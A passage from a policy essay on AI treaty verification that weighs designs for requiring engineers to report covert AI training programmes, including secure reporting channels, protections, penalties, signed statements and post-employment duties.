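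Publicity might make a duty feel more real. Bohn wanted governments to publicise the reporting laws and proposed treating failure to do so as a major violation. Officials from the treaty body could explain the rules to AI safety staff in person at regular training sessions. If a government allowed the training for years and then stopped it, the other parties would have an early warning.

The report then has to reach someone outside. Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary tools for private communication do not protect people who are under video surveillance or whose computers the state has compromised. They propose sending relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors have secured, with every visit the same length so that nobody stands out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly calls for channels that can withstand intense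 state surveillance. Portnoy proposed a cheaper method, using the post. The treaty body would send test letters from all over the country, and missing letters would be a sign that the state was interfering. But a state could let the test letters through and still watch who posted the real reports.

The treaty body also has to recognise a serious report among many weak ones. Portnoy feared that violators would flood it with false alarms. He took some comfort from the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government to comment. Only about 18 cases went to a higher body. Rotblat suggested ignoring all anonymous reports. This would reduce the number of false alarms but could also silence an engineer inside a covert programme.

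A good report may still not lead to an inspection, for political reasons. In Scher and colleagues' draft, inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. If either was running the covert programme, it could apparently block the inspection. The other could still use its own intelligence agencies and apply pressure, but an engineer who knew the rule might reasonably doubt that reporting was worth the risk. In at least 40% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower had to overcome doubt that anyone would act.

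Protection is probably the weakest part of such a duty. Danish controllers could rely on their own government for secrecy and immunity, but people facing a hostile government would mainly have to protect themselves by leaving the country. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for safe-conduct travel documents and help with secure transit. Portnoy could not see how anyone would secure a right to travel if a hostile government opposed it, and it is still hard to see. The draft's provisions could help an engineer who is already abroad at a conference, but not one at a closed site.

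Penalties for silence add little in this situation, because prosecution would usually require a change of government first. The penalties could also keep people quiet after that change, since an engineer who had said nothing for years would have reason to hide it.

### Two kinds of concealment

These obstacles are much smaller when a company is hiding its work from a government that wants to obey the treaty. The table compares the two situations.

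| What has to work | A company hides work from its government | A government hides work from the treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer feels bound | The treaty and national law agree | The treaty and the state's orders conflict |
| Someone outside can act | A regulator can search the site and seize records | Inspectors need access that the state may refuse |
| Protection is credible | Courts can award damages or restore the job | Mostly asylum, for people who can leave |
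| Silence has a price | Prosecutors are willing, if they learn who knew | No prosecution while the government stays in power |

The company's lack of an honest internal channel matters less because its staff can turn to an honest external one. South African auditors, for example, report managers to a national regulator before confronting them. A duty backed by penalties could plausibly increase reporting, particularly if the law also protected employees, which it does not have to do for an outside audit firm. An engineer would still risk dismissal and a damaged career, but would have the state's support.

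An engineer may not know who is behind a violation. Suppose an engineer discovers that the company is training a model in an unregistered data centre. If the directors are acting alone, the national regulator is the best recipient, because it can send investigators the next day. If a ministry ordered the work, telling the regulator may amount to telling the violators. Some cases fall in between, such as a military agency that conceals a project from its own head of government.

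To deal with this uncertainty, a treaty could let people fulfil the duty by reporting directly to the treaty body, which would decide whether to involve the national authorities. The treaty body would also need a rule against tipping off, like the one for banks, so that it did not alert a government before securing the evidence. Governments that obey the treaty would probably dislike having their companies' employees bypass them, and the extra step could delay action in simple cases. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because a delay in a company case would do far less harm than sending an engineer to report to the people running the programme.

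### Comparing the designs

The ratings in this table are judgements based on evidence about auditors, compliance staff and whistleblowers, because nobody has tried any of these designs in an AI treaty.

| Design | Against a company | Against a government | How a violator could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty without penalties | Some help | Slight help | Forbid reporting and exclude duty-holders |
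| Duty with penalties | Probably the largest increase in reports | Little more than a duty without penalties | Refuse to prosecute silence |
| Regular signed statements | Useful | Useful if people sign in private | Choose or threaten the signatories |
| Staff paid by the treaty body | Strong at known sites | Strong at known sites | Move the work elsewhere |
| Duty that continues after the job | Useful | Useful for people who can travel | Restrict travel and extend secrecy rules |

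A duty without penalties imposes little burden and creates no pressure to file trivial reports, yet it still provides the legal defence and a reason to refuse orders. The reporting clause in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, for example, sets no penalty of its own for staying silent. Penalties make most sense for companies, where a court can enforce them. Drafters would need to combine them with leniency for late reports, so that people who had hesitated could still come forward.

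Signed statements are useful partly because the treaty body can learn from a missing one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people must sign each quarter and 1% fail to do so because of illness, travel or forgetfulness. If three more refuse because they know about a covert programme, about 103 statements will be missing. That is few enough for the treaty body to interview everyone who didn't sign, so the employer could not tell from an interview which three had refused on purpose.

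Asking staff to sign works only if they can refuse safely. A manager could watch them sign at their desks, but if they signed during the private visits that Baker and colleagues propose, the manager would learn only that they attended. Staff would then have a duty to answer a question truthfully, which is probably easier for a frightened person than volunteering an accusation. A government could send impostors or leave out the people who know too much, but any real employees in the group could report the deception.

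Governments also seem more willing to allow interviews than to accept a general duty to report. The International Atomic Energy Agency has wide authority to interview people involved in states' nuclear programmes under agreements called Additional Protocols, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The paper also describes the use of whistleblowers and other human sources as often informal.

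Staff paid by the treaty body don't depend on the employer, but if they are citizens of the country they monitor, the state can still prosecute them or threaten their families. Baker and colleagues mention hiring citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, which could also work for resident staff. A government might expel them or keep them out of certain buildings, but the treaty body would learn something from either step.

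A duty that continued after employment would cover people when their employer had less power over them. It would also increase the number of people who might report. If a programme of 20 people replaced five a year, 35 people would have known about it after three years. If each had a 3% chance of reporting, independently of the others (again a doubtful assumption), the chance of at least one report would rise from 46% to 66%. Secrecy obligations usually continue after employment too, so the exception in national law would have to last as long.

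Scher and colleagues' draft allows for interviews with people who used to work on restricted research and for monitoring of their employment. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Rotblat proposed that scientists' own organisations keep a register and look for unexplained changes of workplace or gaps in publication. Such follow-up would make recruitment harder to hide. If a tester officially retired but secretly joined a hidden laboratory, the treaty body would still expect them at the next yearly interview and would have reason to ask questions if they did not come.
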